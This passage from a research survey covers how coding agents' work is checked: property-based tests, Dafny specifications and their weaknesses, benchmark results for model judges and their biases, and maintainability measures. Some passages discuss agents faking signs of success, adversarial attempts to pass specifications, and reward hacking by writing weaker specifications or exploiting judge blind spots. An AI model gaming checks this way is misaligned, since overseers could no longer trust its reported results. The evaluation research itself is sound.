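That test comes from *Can Large Language Models Write Good Property-Based Tests?* (2023). Vikram, Sunshine and colleagues gave three models the documentation of 40 functions from Python libraries. The best results came from GPT-4 when it first listed up to five properties and then wrote a test for each. About 42% of those tests ran without error and passed. To check whether the tests could detect faults, the researchers planted some that made a function violate its documentation. GPT-4 wrote a correct test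 for only 21% of the documented properties. The rest had no test, a broken or wrong one, or one that passed whether or not the property held, much as the first sorting test passes the empty list.

Later tools let the model run and revise its tests. In *Agentic Property-Based Testing* (2025), an agent reads a module's source code, documentation and callers, and may test only properties claimed for the code. If a test fails, the agent decides whether the code or the test is at fault, and rewrites the test if the test is wrong. Using Claude Opus 4.1, the agent examined 933 Python modules and reported 984 likely bugs. The researchers judged 28 of a sample of 50 (56%) to be real. They drew the sample from the 80% of reports that a model had ranked highest, so the share among all 984 is probably lower.

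Naziri, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests*, ran the same agent with newer models on ten large programs, including the database PostgreSQL and the compilers GCC and Clang. They filed 180 bug reports. Of these, 44 duplicated reports that others had filed after the model's training data ended, so the model couldn't have copied them. Maintainers confirmed 65 of the other 136, rejected 3 and had not yet answered 68. The low number of rejections is encouraging, although maintainers may have answered the clearest reports first.

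Most of these bugs were wrong results, which a fuzzer that looks for crashes would miss. On the two compilers, the specialized fuzzers MetaMut and GrayC found 23 and 4 crashes and the agent found 4, with no overlap. The fuzzers also reached more of the compilers' code. Naziri and colleagues therefore suggest using a mature fuzzer to generate the inputs and a model to supply the properties.

The agent did less well on behavior that a program doesn't show. For example, a test has to exceed one of the limits of the scheduling program cronie and check what happens to find out how cronie reads a line of its configuration.

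In 78% of the tests, the property came from the program's documentation. An agent that has just written an invoice endpoint usually has only a short task description and its own code to work from, so its properties may be worse. Tanaka, Tanaka and colleagues (2025) studied newly generated code in *Understanding the Characteristics of LLM-Generated Property-Based Tests in Exploring Edge Cases*, but only for 16 small problems. They recommend combining property-based tests with ordinary ones.

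### Checks that agents write for whole tasks

A property covers one aspect of one function, whereas *VerifierBench* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) asks agents to write a complete check for a task. The agent gets the same instruction and environment as an agent doing the task, but it writes a program that returns PASS or FAIL for any attempt. The 222 tasks involve calling software tools, changing the state of a service such as a bank's customer records, or repairing code from SWE-bench Verified.

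Yin and colleagues then ran each checking program on hidden attempts, 4,993 in total. The 1,566 valid attempts include solutions that differ from the reference solution but meet every requirement. The 3,427 invalid attempts include partial solutions and 798 attacks, such as faking a sign of success.

| Model | Valid attempts accepted | Invalid attempts rejected | Attacks accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
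| GPT-6 Astra | 67.4% | 94.6% | 7.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 67.7% | 86.3% | 13.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 70.2% | 83.2% | 13.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 56.8% | 96.0% | 0.8% |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Mini | 21.1% | 89.5% | 3.7% |
| Range of all 19 models | 21.1–70.2% | 79.2–96.3% | 0.8–13.6% |

Wrong rejections were more common than wrong acceptances for every model. They were most frequent on tasks that change a service's state, where the average model's checks accepted 28% of valid attempts, compared with 40% on code and 79% on tool calls.

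In the records of nine models, 88–96% of wrong rejections came from checks that rejected every attempt at their task, valid or not. One task required an agent to handle a customer's request to close a credit card. GPT-6 Astra's check listed permitted operations but left out a harmless query that the task allowed, and it rejected all nine valid attempts. GPT-6 Astra had tested the check only on an attempt without that query, and even that attempt failed because the model had used up its allowance of test runs.

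A low rate of accepted attacks can be misleading, because a check that rejects everything accepts no attacks. On the tasks that change a service's state, GPT-5.6 Sol's checks accepted none of the attacks but only 23% of the valid attempts.

An agent can often avoid this failure by solving the task first. For a task about exchanging a purchase, Claude Opus 4.8 in the Claude Code harness carried out the exchange and recorded the resulting state. Its check then classified all 17 attempts correctly. In another harness, the same model based its check on an exchange it had never completed, and the check rejected every valid attempt.

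Yin and colleagues discarded 45 of their initial 267 tasks because the benchmarks' own checks also had faults. For 35 of those, the grading program had counted skipped tests as passes.

### How a program verifier works

Even a good property-based test tries only a sample of inputs. A program verifier tries to prove that a rule holds for all of them. In Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, a sorting method might look like this in simplified form:

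```dafny
method Insert(list: seq<int>, x: int) returns (longer: seq<int>)
  requires Ordered(list)
  ensures Ordered(longer)
  ensures multiset(longer) == multiset(list) + multiset{x}

method Sort(items: seq<int>) returns (result: seq<int>)
  ensures Ordered(result)
  ensures multiset(result) == multiset(items)
{
  result := [];
  for i := 0 to |items|
    invariant Ordered(result)
    invariant multiset(result) == multiset(items[..i])
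  {
    result := Insert(result, items[i]);
  }
}
```

A line with `requires` is a precondition, which the caller must guarantee. `Insert` puts a number in its proper place, which only makes sense if the list is already in order. A line with `ensures` is a postcondition, which the method guarantees. A multiset is a collection that counts repeated items, so the two postconditions of `Sort` are the same two properties as before.

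The loop can run any number of times, so the verifier can't go through every case. It uses a loop invariant instead, a statement that is true before and after every round. The invariant here is that `result` is in order and contains exactly the first `i` items. The proof has three steps:

1. The invariant holds at the start, because an empty list is in order and contains the first zero items.
2. If it holds before a round, it holds afterwards, because `Insert` keeps the list in order and adds exactly one item.
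3. When the loop ends, `i` equals the length of the input, so `result` is in order and contains all the items. These are the postconditions.

The verifier turns each step into a logical formula and gives it to a solver, a program that looks for values that would make the step fail. If the solver proves that none exist, the step holds for lists of every length. The solver may also run out of time, leaving the step unproved even if the code is correct.

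In the second step, Dafny uses only the postconditions of `Insert`, not its code. If `Sort` had only its first `ensures` line, Dafny would also verify a method consisting of `result := []`.

### Weak and vacuous specifications

*DafnyCert* (Silva, Amaral and colleagues, 2026) defines such failures exactly. A specification is strong if its postcondition allows exactly one output for every input that meets its precondition, and weak if it allows more than one for at least one such input. A sorting specification that requires only that the output be in order is weak, because for the input `[2, 1]` it allows `[1, 2]`, `[]` and `[7]`.

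A specification is vacuous if no input meets its precondition. If `Sort` required a list with fewer than zero items, any code would pass verification. To detect this, a verifier can try to prove a false statement, such as 1 = 2, at the end of the code. A successful proof means the assumptions contradict each other.

Silva and colleagues' tool shows that a specification is weak by producing a second program that also verifies, along with an input on which the two programs disagree. It makes small changes to the original program, keeps the versions that still verify, and runs them on inputs from Hypothesis. In one example, the original program computes how many rungs to add to a ladder so that no step is too long. Its postcondition requires only that the result isn't negative, so a program that always returns 0 also verifies. For a ladder with a single rung at height 463 and a maximum step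 of 1, the original returns 462. Anyone can rerun the proof and both programs without trusting the tool that found them.

To show that a specification is strong, the tool calls the method twice with the same input and uses Dafny to try to prove that the results are equal. Because Dafny uses only the postconditions, the proof succeeds only if they allow at most one result for each input.

Of 3,910 verified methods from two benchmarks, 3,323 (85%) had weak specifications. In single-method files from one benchmark, VeriEquivBench, 70% of the specifications labeled strong were actually weak. In the other benchmark, 20 of the 218 human-assigned labels were wrong, and 19 of those 20 were on weak specifications labeled strong.

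Some weak specifications are deliberate, so the 85% is not a defect rate. For example, a method that finds a number in a list may be allowed to return any position where the number occurs. Others are accidental, even in serious software. Silva and colleagues describe IronFleet, a verified distributed system whose specification did not require it to carry out each request exactly once. When researchers switched off the code that removes duplicate requests, the system still passed verification.

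Specifications can also be tested on known results. In *How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) had models write specifications for 164 small programming problems. A specification passed if a model proved that it accepted all the correct outputs, and if no proof was found that it accepted a wrong one. The best model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, succeeded on 28% of the problems and the worst on 1%. The scores are a weak measure of the specifications' quality, however, because a good specification failed if the model couldn't write the proofs. Even for specifications by human experts, the best model completed the proofs for all correct outputs on only 30% of the problems.

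### Translating a specification back into English

A strong specification can still describe the wrong program. In *claimcheck*, the benchmark of Amster, Baker and colleagues (2026) includes a contract for a method that should remove the first item of a list. The contract allows exactly one output, but that output is the list without its last item.

A model that has just read "remove the first item" tends to interpret the contract as matching and may miss a wrong index. Amster and colleagues' tool therefore uses two models. The first translates the contract into plain English without seeing the requirement, and the second checks whether the translation means the same thing as the requirement. The translation of the faulty contract describes a list with "all elements except the last one", so the mismatch is easy to see.

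The benchmark has 3,234 pairs of a requirement and a formal statement, in Dafny and three languages for mathematical proofs. Some statements have a planted error, and others are rewritten without a change in meaning so that a model can't score well by flagging everything that looks edited. All 182 defective Dafny pairs still pass verification.

Amster and colleagues score each method by averaging the share of faithful pairs it accepts and the share of defective pairs it flags. A single model that reads both texts scored 80–84%, depending on the language, and 83–89% when given a list of harmless rewrites and typical errors. The two-model method scored 88–93%. On Dafny, it accepted 92% of the faithful contracts and flagged 94.5% of the defective ones. On Lean, one of the proof languages, it flagged 88% of the defective statements, compared with 96% for the single model with the list, and scored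 higher only because it accepted more faithful statements.

The advantage may not last as models improve. When Amster and colleagues repeated the comparison with other judges, which could also read the specification, the gain was up to 27 points for the weakest judge and disappeared for the strongest. The errors were planted in textbook programs and competition problems, and they may be easier to detect than the mistakes models make in large projects.

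### Specifications written from faulty code

An agent often writes the specification after the code, and the code may be wrong. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this situation with 500 correct and 903 incorrect C programs from programming contests. Three models wrote specifications from each program and its requirement, without being told whether the program was correct.

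A faithful specification matches the requirement, so an incorrect program should fail verification against it. Only about a quarter of the incorrect programs received a specification that met both conditions. GPT-5.5's specifications let 33 incorrect programs pass. In 27 of these cases, the model had described the faulty code's behavior instead of the required behavior, and in the other 6 the specification was too weak. The classification relies on test runs and agreed only moderately with human judgment. It also left 303 of GPT-5.5's specifications unclassified, so the true share of faithful ones may be higher.

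Proofs often failed for correct programs too. GPT-5.5's specifications verified only 126 of the 500. About one in five programs that passed was wrong (33 of 159), and a failure was weak evidence of a bug. The problem is more serious when developers train a model on a verifier's results, because writing a weaker specification may be the easiest way to earn the reward.

### SWE-Proof's attack on its own specifications

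Ma, Mikek and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-PROOF*, built specifications for all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. The projects are too large to verify completely, so their method covers only the functions that a repair changes:

1. A model that can read the reference patch and the hidden tests writes a specification. It also translates the faulty and the repaired code into a language that a verifier accepts.
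2. For each unchanged function that the repair calls, the model either describes the function in full or writes an axiom, an assumption about what it does. A program tests each axiom by running the real function on many inputs.
3. The verifier must prove the repaired code correct and must fail to prove the faulty code.
4. Other models attack the specification. They look for correct code that it rejects and incorrect code that it accepts.

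One task, django-11179, concerns a bug in Django. When the framework deleted certain objects, it removed the row from the database but left the old identifier on the object in memory. The repair clears the identifier. Attacking models wrote 20 candidate programs that were meant to satisfy the specification while violating the request. One of them couldn't be translated for the verifier. The other 19 reached it, and none broke the specification. Five of them show how it held:

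| Candidate | Result |
|---|---|
| Deletes the row but keeps the identifier, as in the original bug | Rejected: the identifier must be gone |
| Returns the database's own count of deletions | Rejected: the code has no permission to read that count |
| Tries again after the database refuses the deletion | Rejected: the first try used up the one permitted deletion |
| Does the job and then loops forever | Rejected: the method must finish |
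| Clears the identifier first and restores it if the database refuses | Verified, and correct: as a patch, it passes all the tests |

An earlier version of the specification let two incorrect programs pass verification because they read information from the database that the real code could get only with an extra query. The final version blocks these and similar attacks by removing permission to read any of the database's internal records. Surviving 20 attacks does not prove that the specification has no other gaps, and a stronger attacker might find one.

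Ma and colleagues also measured how much the specifications help an agent. Claude Opus 4.8 resolved 85.0% of the tasks without help and 94–96% with the finished specification. Some of the gain comes from knowing which functions to change, but the agent still resolved about 7 percentage points more tasks with the specification than with that information alone. When the agent had to write its own specification, it resolved 84–86%, no better than without one.

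The agents' specifications were usually accurate about the functions they covered, but they covered too few functions. Between 46% and 61% of the specifications passed an audit by other models, depending on the verifier, and missing behavior was the most common reason for failure.

Another audit looked for inputs on which the unaided agent's patches behaved differently from the reference patches. It reduced the success rate from 85.0% to 58.2%, rejecting nearly a third of the patches that had passed the tests. (Ma and colleagues report 26.8%, but that is a share of all tasks.) Not every difference is a defect in the agent's patch, since reference patches also have faults.

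### What a proof settles, and what a specification can express

A proof shows that the code meets its specification on every permitted input, provided that the verifier works correctly and the axioms are true. For SWE-Proof, the Python patch must also behave like the translated version that the verifier checked. The proof does not show that the specification describes the intended behavior.

Sometimes even the request doesn't determine the right specification. In a task from the machine-learning library scikit-learn, the reported bug is that a list of thresholds can start with a value above 1, and the proposed fix is to limit the values to 1. The maintainers instead set the first threshold to infinity, and the hidden tests require infinity. A specification that followed the issue exactly would accept code that fails those tests. Comparing the specification with the request couldn't reveal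 this problem, because the request doesn't include the maintainers' decision.

Many security rules are easy to state. For the invoice endpoint, a postcondition could require that any invoice it returns belongs to the logged-in customer. This is weak by Silva and colleagues' definition, since an endpoint that refuses everyone satisfies it, but it rules out the leak. A second postcondition can require the endpoint to return the invoice to its owner.

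Ordinary postconditions describe values, so they miss flaws that appear only in how the program runs. The Django password function that reveals which usernames exist always returns the right answer, but it returns faster for some accounts. A specification can rule this out only if it includes running time. One of SWE-Proof's specifications for django-11179 similarly restricts database access by allowing exactly one deletion, while two others for the same task don't specify the number of database operations.

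When Ma and colleagues applied their method to 266 larger tasks from SWE-Bench Pro, they could not write a suitable specification for 22 of them. In 16 of those 22, the patch only moved or renamed code, and in 2 others it changed effects outside the values that the code computes. Maintainability and side effects often involve such changes. For example, `cents_to_text` returns the same text as `format_money`, so every postcondition about that text holds for both. The upgraded image library doesn't appear in the inputs or outputs of `get_invoice`.

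## Accuracy studies of models that judge code

A postcondition can't detect the duplicate helper `cents_to_text`, but a person reading the code can. A model-based judge also reads the code, so it can grade duplication, readability or fit with the request. Most accuracy studies, however, measure only whether a judge can tell correct code from incorrect code, because tests provide an answer to check the judge's verdict against.

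### Four forms of judge

The simplest judge is a model that is given the task and the patch and returns a single grade, say from 1 to 10. The grade can reflect problems that tests and analyzers may miss, such as a misleading name or a fix in the wrong place. But solutions graded separately often get the same grade, according to research cited in *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (Gerek, Zahorulko and colleagues, 2026).

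A pairwise judge avoids ties by choosing the better of two solutions. This suits best-of-n selection, where only the ranking matters, but it doesn't show whether either solution is good enough to merge.

A rubric breaks the verdict into criteria. Maintainers write FrontierCode's criteria by hand, while Gerek and colleagues use an agent. The agent explores the repository as it stood before the change and writes yes-or-no criteria weighted from 1 to 3. Another model, which is given the request and the patch but not the repository, marks each criterion as met or unmet. The score is the weighted share of criteria met.

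A rubric for the invoice endpoint might have three criteria: the endpoint returns a customer's own invoice (weight 3), it refuses requests for other customers' invoices (weight 3), and the patch leaves unrelated dependencies alone (weight 2). A patch that meets only the first scores 3/8, or 38%. The agent writing the rubric could also find `format_money` while exploring, but its instructions limit it to criteria that any correct implementation can meet. This keeps unusual but valid patches from losing points, and it probably rules out requiring patches to reuse that function.

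An agent can also act as the judge. It could start the service, request an invoice as a second customer, and search the repository for functions that format money. This gives it evidence that isn't in the patch or a rubric, but it may look in the wrong places.

Gerek and colleagues tested their rubrics on 7,291 SWE-bench Verified patches. On average, a passing patch outscored a failing patch for the same task 83% of the time, with ties counted as half. Writing a rubric typically cost 25 cents, and grading a patch cost half a cent. These results support using rubrics where a project has no usable tests. They are little evidence about maintainability, because a rubric that agreed perfectly with the tests would provide no information beyond the test results.

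### Raw agreement and Cohen's kappa

Human verdicts can cover more than tests do. At Google, Shi, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Human-in-the-Loop Framework for Reliable Patch Evaluation*, studied 115 patches for 48 bugs that sanitizers had reported. Every patch passed the test that reproduced its bug. Three engineers labeled each patch valid or invalid and discussed their disagreements until they had one label. Gemini 2.5 Pro then judged the same patches with a rubric for each bug. The published rates imply these counts:

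| | Engineers: valid | Engineers: invalid | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge: valid | 41 | 22 | 63 |
| Judge: invalid | 3 | 49 | 52 |
| Total | 44 | 71 | 115 |

The judge and the engineers agreed on 90 of the 115 patches (78%). But a judge that rejected every patch would have agreed with the engineers on 71 (62%).

Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement by chance. The judge accepted 55% of the patches and the engineers 38%. If their verdicts were unrelated, both would accept about 21% of the patches and both would reject about 28%, for a total of 49%. Kappa is the agreement beyond chance divided by the most there could be:

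kappa = (78% − 49%) / (100% − 49%) = 0.57

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance would produce. The judge that rejects everything gets 0.

Correcting for chance agreement matters most when one label dominates. In *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra labeled 80 pieces of patches as required or unneeded. They agreed on 72 of them (90%), but kappa was only 0.63, which implies that they would have agreed on about 73% by chance alone.

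Kappa also depends on what counts as agreement. *Reward-Free Code Alignment from Pretrained or Fine-Tuned LLM* (2026) compared the numerical grades of three older models with those of one human annotator. The best model had a kappa of 0.64 when grades within three points counted as agreement, and 0.38 when they had to be within one point.

### How engineers refine a rubric

People also need a shared rubric to grade patches consistently. In a preliminary study by Shi and colleagues, three engineers wrote their own rubrics for five bugs and graded 52 patches. Their agreement, measured with a three-rater version of kappa, was 0.31. When two of them used the same rubric, kappa ranged from 0.53 to 0.84. An engineer who graded the same patches with two different rubrics often reached different verdicts, with kappas of 0.35 to 0.49.

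For the main study, Gemini drafted each rubric from the bug report and the reference fix. Each draft described the bug's cause, listed requirements and gave examples of acceptable and unacceptable fixes. One engineer then edited the draft, and another checked the edits.

The engineers changed 44 of 50 drafts, mostly by deleting text. In 31 drafts they removed unnecessary demands, such as a rule that changes must be minimal. In 10 they loosened requirements that only a copy of the reference fix would have met, and in 9 they corrected false statements, such as a wrong cause for the bug. The median edit was 14% of the draft's length.

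| Judge's guidance | Valid patches accepted, of 44 | Invalid patches accepted, of 71 | Kappa, all patches | Kappa, undisputed patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference fix only | 37 | 29 | 0.39 | 0.44 |
| Draft rubric | 29 | 19 | 0.38 | 0.52 |
| Refined rubric | 41 | 22 | 0.57 | 0.75 |

The patch counts here are again calculated from the published rates. With the refined rubrics, the judge accepted 12 more valid patches than with the drafts, but also 3 more invalid ones. Editing the rubrics thus made it less likely to reject good patches but no better at catching bad ones. After the editing, 49 of its 52 rejections were right, but 22 of its 63 acceptances were wrong, so it would work better as a filter before human review than as the final check.

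The comparison favors the refined rubrics because the engineers used them to label the patches. An error in a rubric could mislead both the engineers and the judge without lowering kappa. Some patches were also hard to label. The engineers initially disagreed on 34, including 14 of the 22 that the judge wrongly accepted.

### Judges that reject correct code

A judge without a rubric can reject far more good code. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, gave five models short Python functions from three benchmarks, each in a correct and a faulty version. The models had to decide from the description and the code, without running anything, whether the function met its requirement. The prompts asked for a verdict alone, for a verdict with an explanation, or for a verdict with an explanation and a repair of any code the model rejected. These are the results for one of the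 benchmarks, HumanEval:

| Model | Correct code rejected: verdict only | With explanation | With explanation and repair | Faulty code accepted: verdict only | With explanation and repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.2% | 58.5% | 73.2% | 2.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 25.6% | 23.2% | 34.1% | 8.5% | 5.5% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 26.2% | 34.1% | 36.0% | 2.4% | 0.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.3% | 86.6% | 84.1% | 17.1% | 6.1% |
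| Mistral Small 3.1 | 35.9% | 31.1% | 48.8% | 6.7% | 4.9% |

Rejections of correct code are called false positives here, but Jin and Chen call them false negatives. Every model rejected correct code more often on all three benchmarks when it was also asked for an explanation and a repair than when it was asked only for a verdict. Adding only the explanation had mixed effects. A prompt that mentions repairs may lead a model to assume that the code needs one.

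In 48% of the false rejections, the model's stated reason was faulty logic, often without an example of an input on which the code would fail. In another 14%, the model applied a requirement that wasn't in the description. Complaints about style were rare.

These rates come from small functions and mostly superseded models. Some descriptions may also be ambiguous, so a few rejections may be defensible. Still, a judge that rejects a quarter of correct solutions would be a poor way to decide which code to accept.

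Jin and Chen reduced false rejections by running the model's proposed repair. Their program overturns a rejection if the original code passes the tests and the repair either fails them or also passes and gives the same results on extra inputs. Averaged over the five models, false rejections on HumanEval fell from 54.8% to 16.3%, with a small increase in accepted faulty code.

However, the method relies on the benchmark's tests, and a project with good tests has less need for a judge to check correctness. The method would also discard valid complaints about maintainability. If a judge rejected the invoice patch for duplicating `format_money`, the repaired code would return the same text as before, so the program would overturn the rejection.

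### Irrelevant notes that change the verdict

*Bias in the Loop* (Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard, 2026) tested pairwise judges on 5,352 pairs of answers, one correct and one wrong. The pairs covered writing code (2,103), repairing code (2,409) and writing tests (840). The judges were two small open models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, and a GPT model whose version the paper doesn't specify.

When Zhao and colleagues submitted the same pairs twice with the same prompt, GPT repeated its choice in 85% of the pairs for writing code, 93% for repairs and 70% for tests. Qwen3-4B was about as consistent. Qwen2.5-Coder-3B repeated its choice in 59%, 66% and 50%, compared with the 50% expected from choosing at random.

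They then added notes to the prompt without changing either answer. For example, one note described the first answer as confident and constructive in tone and the second as hesitant. The table gives the judges' accuracy on writing code:

| Description of the first answer | Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, correct answer first | Correct answer second | Qwen3-4B, correct answer first | Correct answer second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
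| No note | 61.0% | 44.3% | 67.5% | 75.4% |
| Confident, constructive tone | 92.6% | 8.4% | 76.4% | 66.9% |
| Refined revision of a draft | 86.9% | 16.8% | 76.7% | 65.5% |
| Extended, highly detailed | 30.4% | 72.1% | 57.6% | 80.2% |

Even without a note, the order of the answers affected the two models' choices, in opposite directions. Notes praising tone or refinement moved both models toward the first answer, whether or not it was correct, while notes calling that answer long and detailed moved them away from it.

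GPT was more accurate but sensitive to the notes. When a note attributed the correct answer to a well-known model, GPT's accuracy on tests fell from 77.5% to 62.5%. A note that the correct answer was a refined revision raised its accuracy on writing code from 80.0% to 89.2%. Zhao and colleagues tested GPT only with the correct answer in the favored position, so that increase isn't evidence of better judgment.

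The notes are an artificial test. A note saying that someone has edited an answer for correctness is arguably evidence, and a developer can keep such notes out of the prompt. The accuracy figures also exclude cases without a usable verdict, which made up more than half of Qwen3-4B's cases.

An agent's closing message could influence a judge in a similar way. Li (2026), in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, tested this by showing judges the message in a random subset of cases. The message had no detectable effect on how often judges accepted failed work. Realistic messages may therefore be less of a danger than the notes suggest, at least when the agent hasn't learned to write messages that get its work accepted.

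### Why averaging doesn't remove a shared bias

Developers often run a judge several times and average the scores. This reduces random error but leaves any bias that all the runs share.

Averaging repeated scores reduces a judge's random error but not its bias, so it can make the bias more decisive. Suppose two patches are equally good, but the judge gives the longer one 5 extra points out of 100, and each score has a random error with a standard deviation of 10 points. With one score per patch, the longer patch wins about 64% of the time. Averaging 25 scores per patch cuts the standard deviation to 2 points but leaves the 5 extra points, so the longer patch wins about 96% of the time.

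The same applies to consistency. The note about a confident tone raised Qwen2.5-Coder-3B's consistency on writing code from 59% to 86%, because the model followed the note both times.

Li cites research in which judges favored longer answers, their own output, and text that the judging model could easily predict. The "detailed" note in *Bias in the Loop* had the opposite effect, but claiming that an answer is long is different from making it longer. Developers should measure the bias of the judge and prompt they use. Showing each pair in both orders cancels a simple preference for one position, and adding harmless comments to a patch can reveal a preference for length.

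Using several different models helps only if their biases differ. All five models in Jin and Chen's study raised the same four kinds of objection most often. In *Neurodata Without Boredom* (2026), agents judged other agents' work on converting neuroscience data. Without a reference solution, the judges' ratings correlated at only about 0.25 with a person's, while two people's ratings correlated at 0.61. A judge given the reference still agreed most closely with another judge, at 0.73. Agreement among models can therefore overstate how well they match human judgment.

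### What judges add to tests

The argument for using judges is that they catch defects other checks miss. Shi and colleagues ran their judge with refined rubrics on 504 patches that had passed the tests reproducing the bugs, and it rejected 219. In 61% of the rejections, the main reason was that the patch broke a specific requirement in the rubric, such as a rule about memory management or design. In 27%, it was that the patch hid the symptom or failed to address the cause, for instance by suppressing the sanitizer's error. Some rejections were mistaken, but most were correct if the judge was as reliable on these patches as on the labeled sample.

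Judges are also more accurate when they have better information. Refined rubrics improved accuracy in the Google study, and running code removed most of the false rejections in Jin and Chen's. Shi and colleagues cite an agent that judged AI development tasks against requirements written by people and matched human verdicts 90% of the time. The evidence is strongest for judges that apply specific criteria or can test their claims. It is much weaker for open questions, such as whether code is maintainable, which rarely have a reliable answer to check the judge against.

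### The same judge with a stronger agent

A judge's error rates depend on the code it receives. Li applied three fixed judges to patches from 35 versions of one coding agent, on 250 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. The judges accepted a larger share of the failed patches from more capable versions, even after Li accounted for differences between tasks. Eight configurations of another agent, OpenHands, showed the same pattern, with an average rank correlation of 0.94 between capability and wrong acceptances.

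SWE-bench Verified has flawed tests, so some of these acceptances may be correct, but people have not yet reviewed the patches independently. Strong agents' failures may also be subtler. Either way, the judges' error rates on an old version did not carry over to a new one.

A judge whose error rates differ between versions of an agent can make the new version look better when it isn't. Suppose an old and a new version both solve 60% of tasks. The judge accepts 90% of good patches from either version, but 20% of the old version's bad patches and 30% of the new one's. The measured success rates are then 62% and 66%. A developer who corrects the new figure with the old error rates gets (66% − 20%) / (90% − 20%), or about 66%, still well above the true 60%. In Li's data, such corrections increased the average error in comparing versions from 3.8 to 19.5 points.

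None of this required an agent to optimize against the judge. Optimization could cause a larger shift, because rare mistakes barely affect accuracy on ordinary code. Suppose a judge always accepts code with one particular flaw, and the flaw occurs in 1% of ordinary patches. This lowers the judge's accuracy by at most one percentage point. Training an agent on the judge's approval could make the flaw common, as with flaws that an analyzer misses, and the old accuracy figure would not predict how common.

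Older automatic patch checkers had similar trouble with unfamiliar code. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) describes a test of nine such checkers on 1,988 patches from a different repair tool. The learned classifiers and the similarity-based checkers became less accurate. Li recommends checking a sample of the new agent's own output against reliable labels. The judge's verdicts do little to reduce that work, since adding them to 80 labeled tasks narrowed the uncertainty about the difference between two versions by only 5%.

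## Maintenance experiments: what happens when the code must be changed again

Researchers can test whether code is easy to maintain by asking for another change to it and seeing whether that change succeeds, instead of asking a judge. Several research groups did this with coding agents in 2026. Their results also show that the usual static measures, which a program calculates from the text of the code, reveal little about later changes.

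### What static measures count

Cyclomatic complexity is the number of independent paths through a function. For simple code, it equals the number of decisions plus one. Suppose the invoice service calculates late fees like this:

```python
def late_fee(invoice, customer, today):
    if invoice.paid:
        return 0
    days = (today - invoice.due).days
    if days <= 0:
        return 0
    if customer.exempt:
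        return 0
    if days > 30:
        return invoice.cents * 5 // 100
    return invoice.cents * 2 // 100
```

The function has four decision points, so its cyclomatic complexity is 5. Cognitive complexity also increases with nesting, so putting each condition inside the previous one would raise it without changing the cyclomatic complexity.

Duplication is usually the share of lines that have the same structure as lines elsewhere. Another measure is the number of findings from linters, which are static analyzers for style and common mistakes.

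An agent can lower the average complexity by cutting the function into a chain:

```python
def late_fee(invoice, customer, today):
    if invoice.paid:
        return 0
    return fee_if_unpaid(invoice, customer, today)

def fee_if_unpaid(invoice, customer, today):
    days = (today - invoice.due).days
    if days <= 0:
        return 0
    return fee_if_overdue(invoice, customer, days)
```

Two more functions, `fee_if_overdue` and `fee_by_age`, make the remaining two decisions. Each of the four functions now has a complexity of 2, so the average falls from 5 to 2, although the total rises from 5 to 8. Suppose the company then decides to charge the fee on invoices that customers paid late. In the original, the programmer edits the first condition and the line below it that counts the days. In the new version, those two edits are in different functions, and the programmer has to follow the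 chain of calls to find the second. Splitting a function can help when each part has a clear purpose, but it lowers the average even when the parts don't.

### SlopCodeBench: agents extending their own programs

*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy et al., 2026) tracked such measures while agents built on their own work. The benchmark has 36 problems with 196 steps in total, called checkpoints. In one problem, the agent first writes a tool that searches Python files for text. At later checkpoints it must add support for JavaScript and C++, then the ability to search by code structure, then automatic corrections, and finally support for three more languages. An agent that wrote Python-specific logic throughout the first version has a lot to rewrite. Each checkpoint starts a new session with only the code from the previous one, and the agent never sees the tests.

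Verbosity is the share of lines that are duplicates or match one of 137 patterns of wasteful code, such as a variable that the program uses only once. Erosion measures how much of the program's complexity sits in its most complex functions. Each function has a mass,

mass = cyclomatic complexity × √(lines of code),

and erosion is the share of the total mass in functions with a complexity above 10. Take a program with one function of complexity 12 and 36 lines (mass 72) and four functions of complexity 3 and 9 lines (mass 9 each). Its erosion is 72/108, or 67%. Splitting the large function into two with complexities of 7 and 6 would reduce erosion to zero, whether or not the split made sense.

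Orlanski and colleagues ran 15 models and compared their code with 473 open-source Python repositories, sampling up to 30 commits (saved changes) from each repository's history:

| | Agents | Human repositories |
|---|---|---|
| Average verbosity | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| Average erosion | 0.68 | 0.34 |
| Rise in verbosity per step | 0.0144 | 0.0022 |
| Rise in erosion per step | 0.0264 | 0.0053 |
| Histories in which verbosity rose | 75.5% | 68% |
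| Histories in which erosion rose | 77% | 53% |

In one problem, Claude Opus 4.7's main function grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight checkpoints, and its complexity rose from 13 to 92. The first version used a standard library to read the command-line options. The last version used hand-written code to read seven options, with two nearly identical branches for each.

The difference in levels is large, but the rates of increase are hard to compare because a step is a whole new feature for the agents and the interval between two sampled commits for the repositories. The agents were also writing new programs, and their prompt told them that they only needed to implement the specification. Some human code also scores badly because of a design choice. The machine-learning library Transformers has a verbosity of 0.45, mainly because it keeps a separate implementation for each family of models.

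The researchers then tried a prompt that asked for clean code and listed habits to avoid, such as oversized functions, heavy nesting and single-use variables. These are averages over all checkpoints, without and with that prompt:

| Model | Erosion | Verbosity | Checkpoints passing all tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 0.64 → 0.42 | 0.46 → 0.31 | 11.2% → 11.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.51 → 0.28 | 0.33 → 0.24 | 10.7% → 9.2% |
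| GPT-5.5 | 0.49 → 0.21 | 0.32 → 0.21 | 14.8% → 9.2% |

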